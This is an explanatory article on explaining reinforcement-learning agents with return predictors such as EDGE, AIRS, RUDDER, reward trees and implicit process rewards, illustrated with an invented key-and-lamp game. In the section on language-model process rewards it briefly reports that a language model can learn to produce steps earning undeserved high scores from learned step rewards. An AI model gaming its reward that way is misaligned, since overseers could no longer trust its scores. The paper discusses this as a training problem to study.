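# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents with models that predict episode returns

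## Episodes, returns and what a return predictor can explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. The agent receives numerical rewards as it acts, and training changes its behaviour so that it collects more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces that behaviour, and a person can't work out why the agent won one game and lost the next by reading the network's parameters.

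An investigator can record many of the agent's games and fit a second model, a return predictor, which takes the recording of a whole game and predicts its result. If the model has a simple enough form, the investigator can read from it how much each moment of the game counted towards the prediction. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known model of this kind, which uses a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). The method needs no access to the agent's internals, but a moment can help to predict a result without having helped to cause it.

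### Agent, policy, episode, return

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then produces a reward $r_t$ and a new state. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one complete run, which ends when the agent reaches a goal, fails, or runs out of time.

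The return of an episode is its total reward. Many papers multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more, but Guo and colleagues use the plain sum, $y = \sum_t r_t$. In games that give a reward only at the end, as Pong does in their experiments, the return equals the last reward, $r_T$. They call the return the "final reward" in both cases.

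### The key-and-lamp game

A small invented game helps to keep several distinctions apart. It has four steps, and an episode can go in one of two ways.

| Step | Episode with the key | Episode without the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent takes the key | The agent leaves the key |
| 2 | The agent walks | The agent walks |
| 3 | A lamp lights | The lamp stays dark |
| 4 | The agent tries the door, which opens | The agent tries the door, which stays shut |
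| Return | 1 | 0 |

The lamp lights whenever the agent holds the key, but it has no effect on anything, so removing the bulb would not keep the door shut. The agent's action at step 3 also has no effect on what follows.

Let $k = 1$ if the agent takes the key and $0$ otherwise, let $\ell = 1$ if the lamp lights and $0$ otherwise, and let $y$ be the return. Then $k = \ell = y$ in every episode. Suppose that the agent takes the key in half of its episodes, that it always walks and tries the door, and that the recording does not show the key once it is in the agent's pocket. Then two recorded episodes can differ only at step 1, at step 3 and in their return.

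Researchers use similar test environments. In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) fitted a return predictor to a grid world with six rooms and a corridor, where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a ball behind it. They trained the predictor on 1,000 successful and 1,000 failed episodes.

### Three questions about an agent

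Suppose the agent took the key and opened the door, and someone asks for an explanation. They may want to know which features of the state led the agent to take the key at step 1. They may want a description of the agent's general behavior, or policy, which is to take the key half the time and always try the door. Or they may want to know which of the four steps determined that the episode ended with a return of 1.

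Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by nearly the same division, into methods that explain an action, a policy, or a sequence of interactions. The survey lists 54 works that trace an action to features of the state, but only 13 that explain sequences, the smallest of the three groups. Only four of those 13 identify the important elements within a sequence, including *EDGE* and the method of Liu and colleagues.

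The count of four is probably low. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) classifies explanations differently, by feature, state, dataset and model, and its state-level group includes two methods from 2023, AIRS and StateMask, that are missing from Saulières's list of sequence-level works. The survey also divides this group by how the methods get their data. Some, including *EDGE*, AIRS and the method of Liu and colleagues, work offline from recorded episodes. Others, such as StateMask, interact with the environment while they look for the critical steps.

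A return predictor addresses the question about the result. It takes an episode as input and outputs that episode's return. The investigator extracts from it a number for each time step, called the step weight, and the method labels the steps with the highest weights as critical. These weights don't explain why the agent acted as it did. A predictor for the key game could put all its weight on step 1 without showing why the agent takes the key in one episode and leaves it in the next.

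*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates an agent's behaviour, its outcomes, and predictions of those outcomes. Its example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance to the destination. At the first junction, the left and right routes are equally long, so the direction on the sign explains the car's turn but doesn't affect how far it travels. The car ignores the distances, but an observer can use them to predict the rest of the journey. The lamp, like the distance on the sign, predicts the result well but has no influence on it.

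In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the same three researchers argued that explaining a model that estimates an agent's future reward explains the model's predictions but not the agent's performance. Their argument concerns state features, whereas a return predictor assigns weights to time steps, but the same concern applies. Those weights help explain the prediction, and an investigator needs separate evidence to show that they also explain the outcome.

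### What the investigator needs to have

Guo and colleagues start from $N$ recorded episodes. Episode $i$ consists of its states and actions, $X^{(i)} = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T)$, and its return $y_i$. They use only the states, actions and rewards, and don't assume access to the policy network or any value function the agent may have learned, so the agent can have any internal architecture. Liu and colleagues' predictor uses only video frames and returns, not actions.

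Offline methods depend on what the recorded episodes contain. Cheng and colleagues note that these methods are limited in measuring the importance of states that the episodes never reach. In the extreme case where the agent in the key game always took the key, every return would be 1, and a constant prediction of 1 would fit perfectly without singling out any step as important.

Recordings are enough only for fitting the model. To check whether a step identified as important really mattered, someone has to return to the environment, change the agent's action at that step and let the agent play on. This requires being able to run the policy network, but not to read it.

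### Three things a return predictor resembles

**Value functions.** A value function $V^\pi(s)$ gives the expected return from state $s$ onward for an agent with policy $\pi$. It takes a single state and averages over all the ways the episode might continue. A return predictor takes a whole episode, and the investigator wants to know how much each step contributed to that episode's return.

In the key game, the value before step 1 is 0.5, because the agent takes the key half the time. (Here the state is the game's full state, including what is in the agent's pocket.) Once the agent holds the key, the value is 1, and it stays at 1 through the walk, the lamp and the door. Guo and colleagues mention picking the steps where a value network's output is highest as the most straightforward way to find critical steps, but they don't use it because they assume no access to such a network. Applied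 to state values in the key game, this method would also give the wrong answer, because it would pick steps 2, 3 and 4 and miss step 1, the only step where winning and losing episodes diverge.

Changes in value are more informative than the value itself. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage function, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than what the policy does on average. Taking the key has an advantage of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and every later action has an advantage of 0.

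So the boundary between the two kinds of model is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *RUDDER* (2018) redistributes a delayed reward over the steps of an episode. It trains a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, to predict the return, and treats the change from one prediction to the next as that step's contribution. According to the paper, if such a network is stopped partway, it is a value function of the part of the sequence it has read.

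**Surrogates that imitate the policy.** Researchers fit a surrogate model to another system's behaviour and examine it in that system's place. The most common kind in reinforcement learning copies the agent's choices. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (Sieusahai and Guzdial, 2021) describes a decision tree trained to predict an agent's next action from the positions and velocities of the moving objects in each frame. The tree matched the agent's action about 92% of the time in Breakout and 94% in Gopher. When the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, the figures fell to about 86% and 85%.

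These percentages measure agreement on actions. The tree was trained on pairs of states and actions, without returns. A perfect imitation of the agent in the key game would take the key half the time, walk, and try the door, but nobody could learn from it that the key matters. Guo and colleagues blur the difference between imitating an agent and predicting its returns when they describe their model as approximating the agent's decision-making process. The model's inputs include actions, and it learns to predict only the return.

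The **reward function** is part of the environment and determines the reward the agent receives at each step. In the key game, the reward is 1 when the door opens and 0 otherwise, so the only nonzero reward is at step 4, and the list of rewards gives no information about the key.

When an environment gives reward only once, at the end of an episode, one can also define reward over whole episodes. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) does this with a function $R_{\rm ep}(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and actions, and warns that recovering the function could in the worst case require going through exponentially many sequences. A return predictor estimates something like $R_{\rm ep}$ from the episodes that one agent happened to produce. It can differ from the true function even when it fits those episodes perfectly. In the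 key game, the true function equals 1 when the agent takes the key and tries the door, and it does not depend on the lamp. The predictor $\hat{y} = \ell$ uses only the lamp but still predicts every recorded return correctly.

### Terms for describing and judging an explanation

A self-explainable model's own parameters or outputs serve as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model after training. A researcher can build a return predictor with readable step weights, as Guo and colleagues do, or train an ordinary neural network to predict returns and then run an attribution method on it.

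The surveys use the same words differently, to describe the agent. Saulières reserves "intrinsic" for policies that are interpretable by design and "post-hoc" for explanations produced after the agent has finished learning. *SPOTting the Future* (2026), which keeps the four levels of Cheng and colleagues, likewise describes state-level methods as useful for post-hoc interpretation. *EDGE* is therefore a self-explainable predictor that provides post-hoc explanations of the agent.

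The meanings of "global" and "local" vary similarly. In one usage that Saulières reports, an explanation is local if it concerns a single action and global if it describes the whole policy. For return predictors, a global explanation is the same for every episode of an agent, and a local one is specific to a single episode. Cheng and colleagues classify *EDGE* as global and AIRS as local in this sense. The difference matters for the question about results, because a global set of weights shows which steps tend to decide the agent's episodes, but something else may have decided the particular episode being explained.

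The last two terms describe how good an explanation is. Faithfulness to the predictor is how well the explanation reflects what the return predictor computes, which Guo and colleagues call "explainability". Fidelity to the agent is how much the agent's real return changes when someone changes its actions at the steps named in the explanation.

An explanation that names step 3 is perfectly faithful to the predictor that uses only the lamp, because it describes that predictor exactly. But its fidelity to the agent is zero, because nothing the agent does at step 3 changes the return. Step 4 is the reverse case. The agent tries the door in every recorded episode, so a predictor can fit the data while giving that step no weight, yet an agent that held the key and walked away from the door would end with nothing.

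## Predictors that write the return as a sum over time steps

A weighted sum is about the easiest return predictor to read. It compresses each state to one number, multiplies that number by a weight, and adds up the products:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta_t\, g(s_t) + b$$

Here $g$ is the compression function, $\theta_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and $b$ is a constant. *AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) starts from this model. Its $g$ is principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the direction in which they vary most. A linear regression on the recorded returns then gives the weights.

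### The weighted sum in the key-and-lamp game

Yu and colleagues give the model only states. In the key game, the model could then use only the lamp to predict the return, because the state at step 1 is the same whether or not the agent is about to take the key. So we also give $g$ the action, and suppose that the regression produces these invented numbers, with $b = 0$.

| Step | $g$ with key | $g$ without key | $\theta_t$ | $\theta_t\,g$ with key | $\theta_t\,g$ without key |
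| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (key) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 (walk) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 (lamp) | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 (door) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | | | | 1 | 0 |

The predictor fits the returns perfectly, but its weights explain the game poorly. Step 2 has the second-largest weight, even though the agent walks in every episode and walking therefore can't distinguish a win from a loss. The 0.2 that the walk adds cancels the 0.2 that the door subtracts. The key has a weight of 0.6 and the lamp 0.4, but any two weights that add up to 1 would fit equally well, including 0 for the key and 1 for the lamp.

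The size of a weight also depends on the units of $g$. If $g$ gave the key a 10 instead of a 1, a weight of 0.06 there would produce the same predictions. The products $\theta_t\,g(s_t)$ don't depend on the units. Between the two episodes, they differ by 0.6, 0, 0.4 and 0, which at least rules out the walk and the door.

### From the weighted sum to AIRS

Yu and colleagues object to the linear model for other reasons, one of which is that it ignores how steps depend on each other. Suppose the agent in the key game tries the door only half the time, whether or not it has the key. The return is then 1 only if the agent has the key and tries the door, and no sum of a term for the key and a term for the door can reproduce that. The best linear fit predicts 0.75 when both happen, 0.25 when only one does, and −0.25 when neither does.

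They also object that the weights are the same for all episodes. The weight $\theta_1$ always applies to the first time step, whatever the agent does then, so the weights can't adjust if the agent picks up the key at step 1 in one episode and at step 2 in another. PCA also loses too much information when it reduces a state with many dimensions to one number. It chooses its direction without using the returns, so the number could leave out a lamp that fills a few pixels of a screen, because the agent's position causes much more variation.

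AIRS keeps the sum and replaces its parts. A recurrent network $H$ reads the states in order and outputs a vector $x_t$ for each step, which can carry information about earlier steps. A small neural network $g$ turns $x_t$ into one number, as PCA did before. Another small network, $\theta$, turns the same $x_t$ into a weight, so that every episode has weights of its own:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{t} \theta(x_t)\, g(x_t) + b$$

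All three networks train together on recorded episodes. The loss is the mean squared error of the predicted return plus a penalty, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\rm mse} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_\theta$, whose purpose is to give similar episodes similar weights. Write $f$ for the whole predictor, $X$ for the sequence of vectors $x_t$, and $J^g$ and $J^\theta$ for the matrices of derivatives of $g$ and $\theta$. The penalty is

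$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \left\lVert \nabla_X f(X) - \theta(X)^\top J^g(X) \right\rVert$$

By the product rule, $\nabla_X f = \theta^\top J^g + g^\top J^\theta$, so the penalty equals the size of the remaining term, $g^\top J^\theta$. The penalty is zero when a small change in the episode doesn't change the weights, and the predictor then behaves locally like the linear model it came from.

After training, AIRS computes how strongly the state at each time step correlates with the return across all the recordings, and keeps only the stretch of each episode with the highest correlation. In the experiments this stretch is half as long as the episode. The importance score of step $t$ is $|\theta(x_t)|$ inside the stretch and 0 outside it. In the key game, a filter of this kind could remove the walk or the door, which never vary. But the stretch is the same for every episode, so although AIRS is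 meant to give local explanations, it can only find critical steps within a globally chosen window.

The absolute value hides whether a step helped or hurt. Leaving $g$ out of the score is a bigger problem. In all the experiments, $\theta$ and $g$ are networks of the same shape with the same input, and swapping them doesn't change the sum. Two AIRS models can therefore make identical predictions but give different importance scores. Only the penalty distinguishes the two networks, and Yu and colleagues set its coefficient $\lambda$ to $10^{-6}$.

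The recurrent network makes the step scores even harder to interpret, because $x_t$ describes everything up to step $t$, not just step $t$. A network that retains information about the key can assign the entire prediction to step 4. Yu and colleagues show a successful episode in which an agent takes over a simulated computer network, and AIRS gives the last two steps the highest scores. They point out that this fits the reward design, since the agent earns a large bonus for controlling the whole network. One would also expect these scores from a model that marks the step where the reward arrives.

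### How well AIRS picks steps

The experiments cover four tasks: driving a simulated car, altering malicious programs so that a detector misses them, deciding when a dishonest cryptocurrency miner should publish its blocks, and moving through a simulated company network. The network task has two versions, with the machines in a chain or in a random layout. Episodes last about 15 steps in the mining task, 100 in the network task, 500 in the malware task and 1,000 in the driving task.

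To measure fidelity to the agent, Yu and colleagues replaced the agent's action at the chosen step with a random one, let the agent play on, and recorded how much the return changed. In driving and malware mutation they replaced a whole window of actions, 5% of the episode long. They then divided this change by the change from randomising a step or window picked at random:

$$\mathrm{RRD} = \frac{|R_{\rm select} - R_{\rm origin}|}{|R_{\rm random} - R_{\rm origin}|}$$

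A method that scores 1 on this "relative reward difference" does no better than blind choice. AIRS had the highest average score in all five settings. Its lead over the other return predictors was largest in driving and the chain network. The paper gives exact figures only for the random network, where the gap is small.

| Method | Change in return | RRD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIRS | 1,539 | 1.066 |
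| Highlights (uses the value function) | 1,491 | 1.033 |
| Attention layer on a recurrent network | 1,487 | 1.030 |
| Random step | 1,444 | 1 |
| Trust (uses the value function) | 1,421 | 0.984 |
| Vanilla gradient | 1,395 | 0.966 |
| Linear regression on a recurrent network | 1,395 | 0.966 |
| Integrated gradient | 1,393 | 0.965 |
| Smooth gradient | 1,346 | 0.932 |

The step that AIRS picks changes the return 6.6% more than a random step does, and five of the seven baselines do worse than chance. Yu and colleagues concede that AIRS's lead in RRD is marginal here but call its change in return "much higher" than that of the other methods. However, RRD is the change in return divided by 1,444 for every method, so AIRS has the same percentage lead on both measures, 3.2% over Highlights.

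The AIRS paper reports no test of EDGE, so the table has no fidelity figure for it and doesn't show whether AIRS finds better steps. The most similar baseline is the linear regression, which also uses one set of weights for all episodes but lacks the Gaussian process that EDGE is built on. Wenbo Guo and Xinyu Xing worked on EDGE before AIRS, and the AIRS paper criticises EDGE for its complexity and for giving only global explanations.

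Some of AIRS's success also comes from the correlation filter. Yu and colleagues applied the same filter to every method, which makes the comparison fair, but when they switched it off in the mining task, the fidelity of all the methods dropped quickly. Once they randomised either six of the fifteen mining steps or 30% of a drive, every method including AIRS scored below 1. Their explanation is that a long run of random actions ends the episode early in these tasks, wherever the run falls.

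The stability test trained each model ten times with different random seeds and measured how much the importance scores changed. Linear regression's scores changed least, followed by those of AIRS and the attention layer, and the scores from integrated and smooth gradients changed most. The paper attributes AIRS's slight advantage over attention to the penalty, but its ablations vary only the filter and the number of randomised steps, so it is hard to judge how much the penalty contributed.

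Training AIRS and using it to explain 500 episodes took about 2.4 minutes in the mining task and 13 minutes in the driving task. Yu and colleagues compared this with an exhaustive search, which randomises the action at each state in turn and replays the episode. The search took about six days for driving but only 18 minutes for mining. They could therefore have used the mining search to check whether AIRS picked the steps that mattered most, but they compared only the running times.

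### Letting each step have its own reward

AIRS computes two numbers at each step and reports one of them. Other predictors in this family use a single network that outputs one number per step, and the predicted return is the sum of these numbers. Each step's number is also its score, so there is no need to choose between a weight and a product.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, fitted such a model by least squares:

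$$\min_{\hat r} \sum_{\tau} \Big( \sum_{t} \hat{r}_t(\tau) - R(\tau) \Big)^2$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the return of episode $\tau$, and $\hat{r}_t$ is the learned reward at step $t$. The learned rewards are meant for training agents, not explaining them. An agent that receives one reward at the end of a long episode learns slowly because it can't tell which actions led to the reward, and the learned rewards give it feedback at every step. $\hat{r}_t$ depends only on what happens up to step $t$, because an action can influence only the future and the training method relies on this. The paper treats RUDDER as a special case of its approach.

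The new method worked for training agents on five simulated robot tasks in which the agent saw only the total reward. It scored 3,217 in Walker2d, compared with 266 for a standard algorithm (PPO), and 1,462 in Hopper, compared with 437. Liu, Luo and colleagues also claim to outperform the cross-entropy method, which searches for good policies without gradients, but their table shows that the cross-entropy method scored higher in Humanoid-Standup, with about 96,000 compared with 82,579.

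These scores are weak evidence about whether the step rewards explain anything. When the sum misses the true return, the training procedure adds the difference back in so that a bad fit doesn't mislead the agent, but the fit can still mislead an investigator who reads $\hat{r}_t$ as an explanation. The recorded episodes also come from many versions of the agent, because it keeps changing while the predictor trains. To show interpretability, Liu, Luo and colleagues visualise the learned rewards for a one-legged robot whose task is to hop forward. The rewards rise when it jumps and fall when it lands. This pattern is plausible for a robot rewarded for moving forward, but they didn't test it by changing the robot's actions.

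Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, could check their step rewards, because they wrote the true reward functions themselves. Multiple-instance learning is the problem of learning about individual items when only whole bags of items have labels. An episode is a bag, its steps are the items, and the return is the label. Their predictor carries a hidden state $h_t$ from step to step:

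$$\hat{y} = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

One of their tasks resembles the key-and-lamp game. An agent moves around a plane, and a treasure zone is worth nothing unless the agent has first visited a zone with a key. The recorded state contains only the agent's position. Early and colleagues fitted four models to the returns. One sums step rewards without any memory, and the other three use an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to remember over long sequences.

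| Model | Error on returns | Error on step rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum without memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts only the return | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that sums step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The errors are mean squared errors on unseen episodes. The model without memory predicts returns very poorly, which supports Yu and colleagues' first criticism of the linear predictor. The model in the second row predicts returns best, but its error on step rewards is ten times that of the last model and hardly lower than that of the model without memory. A predictor chosen for its accuracy on returns may therefore still give inaccurate step rewards. This model never computes step rewards during training. Early and colleagues recover them afterwards from the changes between successive predictions, as RUDDER does.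 The last two models compute step rewards as part of training, and their step rewards are far more accurate.

Even accurate step rewards don't show that the key matters. In this task the true reward arrives in the treasure zone, so a perfect model gives the visit to the key zone a reward of 0. The information about the key is in the hidden state. Early and colleagues restricted that state to two dimensions to plot it, and for the key task their best model put steps with the key and steps without it in separate regions. An investigator could look for the step at which the hidden state jumps from one region to the other, but that would be a second explanation, which the sum of step rewards doesn't provide.

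For another task, in which the agent has to charge up before it collects the treasure, Early and colleagues fed the model handwritten routes, such as one that stays in the charging zone for too long, to see how its hidden state responded. They also tested the effect of giving some episodes the wrong return. With one exception, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best model became as inaccurate as the model without memory was on clean labels. All of these labels came from programmed reward functions. The method is intended for people who judge an agent's behaviour, but they left testing it with such people to future work.

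### Reward trees

A neural network can output a reward for each step without making it clear what about the step earned it. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use a decision tree for this purpose. Each branching point in the tree compares one feature of the state or action with a threshold, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16. Every step of an episode ends up in one leaf of the tree, and each leaf has a fixed reward. If an episode spends $n_x$ steps in leaf $x$, whose reward is $r_x$, its predicted score is

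$$\hat{y} = \sum_{x} n_x r_x$$

The tree is a global explanation that also gives local ones, because a reader can list the leaves an episode visited and the reward received in each.

Bewley and Lecue fit the tree to comparisons between episodes, not to returns. A person watches two episodes and says which is better and how confidently, and the algorithm computes a score for each episode from many such judgements. It has no information about which steps mattered, so it gives each step of a $T$-step episode $1/T$ of that episode's score. A leaf's reward is the average share of the steps that fall into it.

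Suppose the key game has one winning episode with score 1 and one losing episode with score 0, and the tree has one leaf for taking the key, one for a lit lamp, and one for everything else. The key leaf and the lamp leaf each hold a single step from the winning episode, so each gets a reward of 1/4. The last leaf holds two steps from the winning episode and four from the losing one, so its reward is $(2 \times \tfrac14)/6 = \tfrac{1}{12}$. The winning episode then scores 2/3 and the losing one 1/3. The tree ranks the episodes correctly but gives the lamp as much credit as the key.

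Much the same thing happened in the experiments. Bewley and Lecue used the judgements of 62 people to fit a tree for a simulated car that has to reach a goal. The goal could be anywhere, but the car always started out facing right, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The tree correctly rewarded being near the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line and gave some reward for facing away from the goal. A car trained on this reward sometimes drove straight on with the goal behind it. In a maze task, most recorded agents that reached the upper third of the maze went on to find the food there, so the tree rewarded being anywhere in the upper third, and the new agent got no extra reward for reaching the food.

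Bewley and Lecue call this causal confusion and suggest collecting more balanced recordings, or asking for new judgements while the agent trains. The tree had the same blind spot as any other predictor fitted to those recordings, but they could find its faulty branches by reading them. They could also break down two late episodes that both ranked in the top tenth by learned reward, and see that the agent had earned its score near the goal in one and by driving straight ahead in the other.

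### Implicit process rewards in language models

Researchers who train language models to do mathematics face a version of the same problem. They can check a final answer automatically, but labelling every step of the working is expensive. An outcome reward model scores a complete answer, and a process reward model scores each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls process reward models "implicit" if they derive step scores without step labels, for instance from outcomes alone.

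Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, obtain such scores by choosing a particular form for the outcome reward. They take two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference $\pi_{\rm ref}$, and train the other, $\pi_\theta$. The reward of an answer $\mathbf{y}$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

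$$r_\theta(\mathbf{y}) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf{y})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(\mathbf{y})} = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t})}$$

The terms of the sum are the step scores, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale. Training uses only labels for correct and incorrect answers.

Because probabilities must add up to 1, the two models can't divide the credit as freely as the weighted sum can. For example, the two episodes of the key game can be written as short texts. If the reference model gives "takes the key" a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.9, then with $\beta = 1$, taking the key scores $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.59$ and leaving it scores $\log(0.1/0.5) \approx -1.61$. The lamp always lights after the agent takes the key. If both models have learned this and give the lighting a probability of 1, it scores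 $\log 1 = 0$. The credit therefore goes to the first event that reveals the result, as it does with changes in a value function. This depends on the trained model giving zero probability to texts that never occur, such as one where the lamp stays dark after the agent takes the key.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to step $t$, which they call $q_t$, is a kind of average over the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer:

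$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\rm ref}}\!\left[ e^{r_\theta(\mathbf{y})/\beta} \,\middle|\, \mathbf{y}_{\le t} \right]$$

This is an exponential average of the outcome reward, although they describe it as an exact expectation. It lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, and can be close to the maximum when $\beta$ is small. If half of the possible endings have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0, the ordinary average is 0.5, but $q_t$ is about 0.97 at the $\beta = 0.05$ used in the experiments. A high running total can therefore mean that a good ending is still possible, even if it isn't especially likely.

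These scores are mainly for selecting and training language models, not for explanation. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on 33,000 mathematical problems with eight solutions each. To test it, they had other language models write many answers to each problem, scored each answer by its worst step, and kept the answer with the highest score. Their model chose better than a version of Math-Shepherd, an earlier method that labels a step by finishing the answer several times from that point, and it used less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it further. The test shows that the scores help to rank whole answers, but a model could do well on it even if its lowest score in a bad solution fell on the wrong line.

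PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) uses the same kind of score during training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover PRIME), it keeps learning step rewards from outcome labels while the language model trains, and combines them with the outcome reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only where the outcome is a plain success or failure. That paper applies implicit rewards to agents that act over many turns, training a model on pairs of episodes to predict which is better from the difference between their summed step rewards.

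Adding up step scores causes a problem in training that also matters to anyone who reads the scores. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that learned step rewards contain errors, which accumulate in the sum, and that a language model can learn to produce steps that get high scores they don't deserve. A method called PURE therefore judges an answer by its worst step instead of the sum.

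## A Gaussian process that predicts the return: the EDGE model

EDGE also predicts the return with a weighted sum over time steps and, like the linear model, uses the same weights for every episode. Each weight multiplies a number from a Gaussian process, which predicts a function's value at one input from its values at similar inputs. The number for a step in one episode can therefore depend on similar steps in thousands of others. Guo and colleagues chose a Gaussian process for this reason, arguing that episodes of the same agent resemble each other and that a recurrent network with an attention layer captures dependencies within each episode but not between episodes.

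### Gaussian-process regression with one data point

Regression estimates an unknown function $f$ from some of its values. Fitting a line or a neural network gives a single function. A Gaussian process gives a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. To specify one, a modeller needs the average value at each input, usually set to zero, and the covariance between the values at any two inputs. The function that gives this covariance is the kernel. EDGE uses the squared-exponential kernel, which for inputs on a line is

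$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length-scale $\ell$ determines how quickly the covariance falls with distance. With $\ell = 1$, the covariance is 1 between an input and itself, 0.607 at distance 1, and 0.011 at distance 3.

Suppose someone measures $f(0) = 1$ without any noise and wants to predict $f(1)$. Before the measurement, $f(1)$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The two values are jointly Gaussian with covariance $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$, so the standard rule for conditioning one Gaussian variable on another gives

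$$\text{mean} = \frac{k(1,0)}{k(0,0)} \times 1 = 0.607, \qquad \text{variance} = k(1,1) - \frac{k(1,0)^2}{k(0,0)} = 1 - 0.368 = 0.632$$

The prediction has moved about 60% of the way from 0 to the measured value, and the variance has dropped by about a third. At distance 3 the mean would be 0.011 and the variance 0.9999, because the measurement provides almost no information that far away. With a longer length-scale, the measurement affects predictions at greater distances. For example, with $\ell = 2$, the mean at distance 1 is 0.882 and the variance is 0.221.

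With $n$ noisy measurements, matrices replace these single numbers. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, give the general formulas, which for a zero average are

$$\mathbb{E}[f_*] = K_{*X}\,(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, \mathbf{y}, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(f_*) = K_{**} - K_{*X}\,(K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} K_{X*}$$

The matrix $K_{XX}$ contains the covariances between all pairs of training inputs, $K_{*X}$ those between the new inputs and the training inputs, and $K_{**}$ those among the new inputs. The vector $\mathbf{y}$ contains the measured values, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

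The kernel has parameters of its own, such as $\ell$. The usual way to choose them is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the measured values after averaging over all functions:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12\, \mathbf{y}^\top (K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{y} - \tfrac12 \log \left| K_{XX} + \sigma^2 I \right| + \text{const}$$

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises flexibility. A kernel with a very short length-scale treats all inputs as unrelated and can fit anything, but it also makes the determinant large, which increases the penalty.

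### Why game states need a deep kernel

The squared-exponential kernel measures similarity by straight-line distance, which works badly on raw game states. In EDGE's version of Pong, a state is a screen of 80 by 80 pixels. When the ball is just in front of the agent's paddle, the agent can still save the point. Once the ball is just behind the paddle, the point is lost, though only a handful of pixels have changed. Moving the opponent's paddle changes more pixels and may matter much less.

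Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues ran into the same problem with photographs of faces. They rotated each face by a random angle and trained models to predict the angle, testing them on people who weren't in the training set. With a squared-exponential kernel on the raw pixels, faces at similar angles were not particularly correlated, and no choice of kernel parameters would have changed this. Their solution was to pass both inputs through a neural network $g$ first and apply an ordinary kernel, called the base kernel, to the outputs:

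$$k_{\rm deep}(x, x') = k\big(g(x),\, g(x')\big)$$

This is a deep kernel. The network and the base kernel train together, so the network learns to place inputs with similar target values close together. In the face experiment, the network reduced each image to two numbers, and faces at similar angles became highly correlated. The error in the predicted angle was 6.07 with the deep kernel and 16.33 with an ordinary Gaussian process, but the deep kernel had 12,000 labelled images, while the ordinary Gaussian process could handle only 1,000.

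A network can also predict the target by itself, but adding a Gaussian process tended to reduce the error in one comparison. On 16 standard regression datasets, a deep kernel with a squared-exponential base had a lower error than the same network alone on 14 and the same error on the other two. In most cases the improvement was less than 10%.

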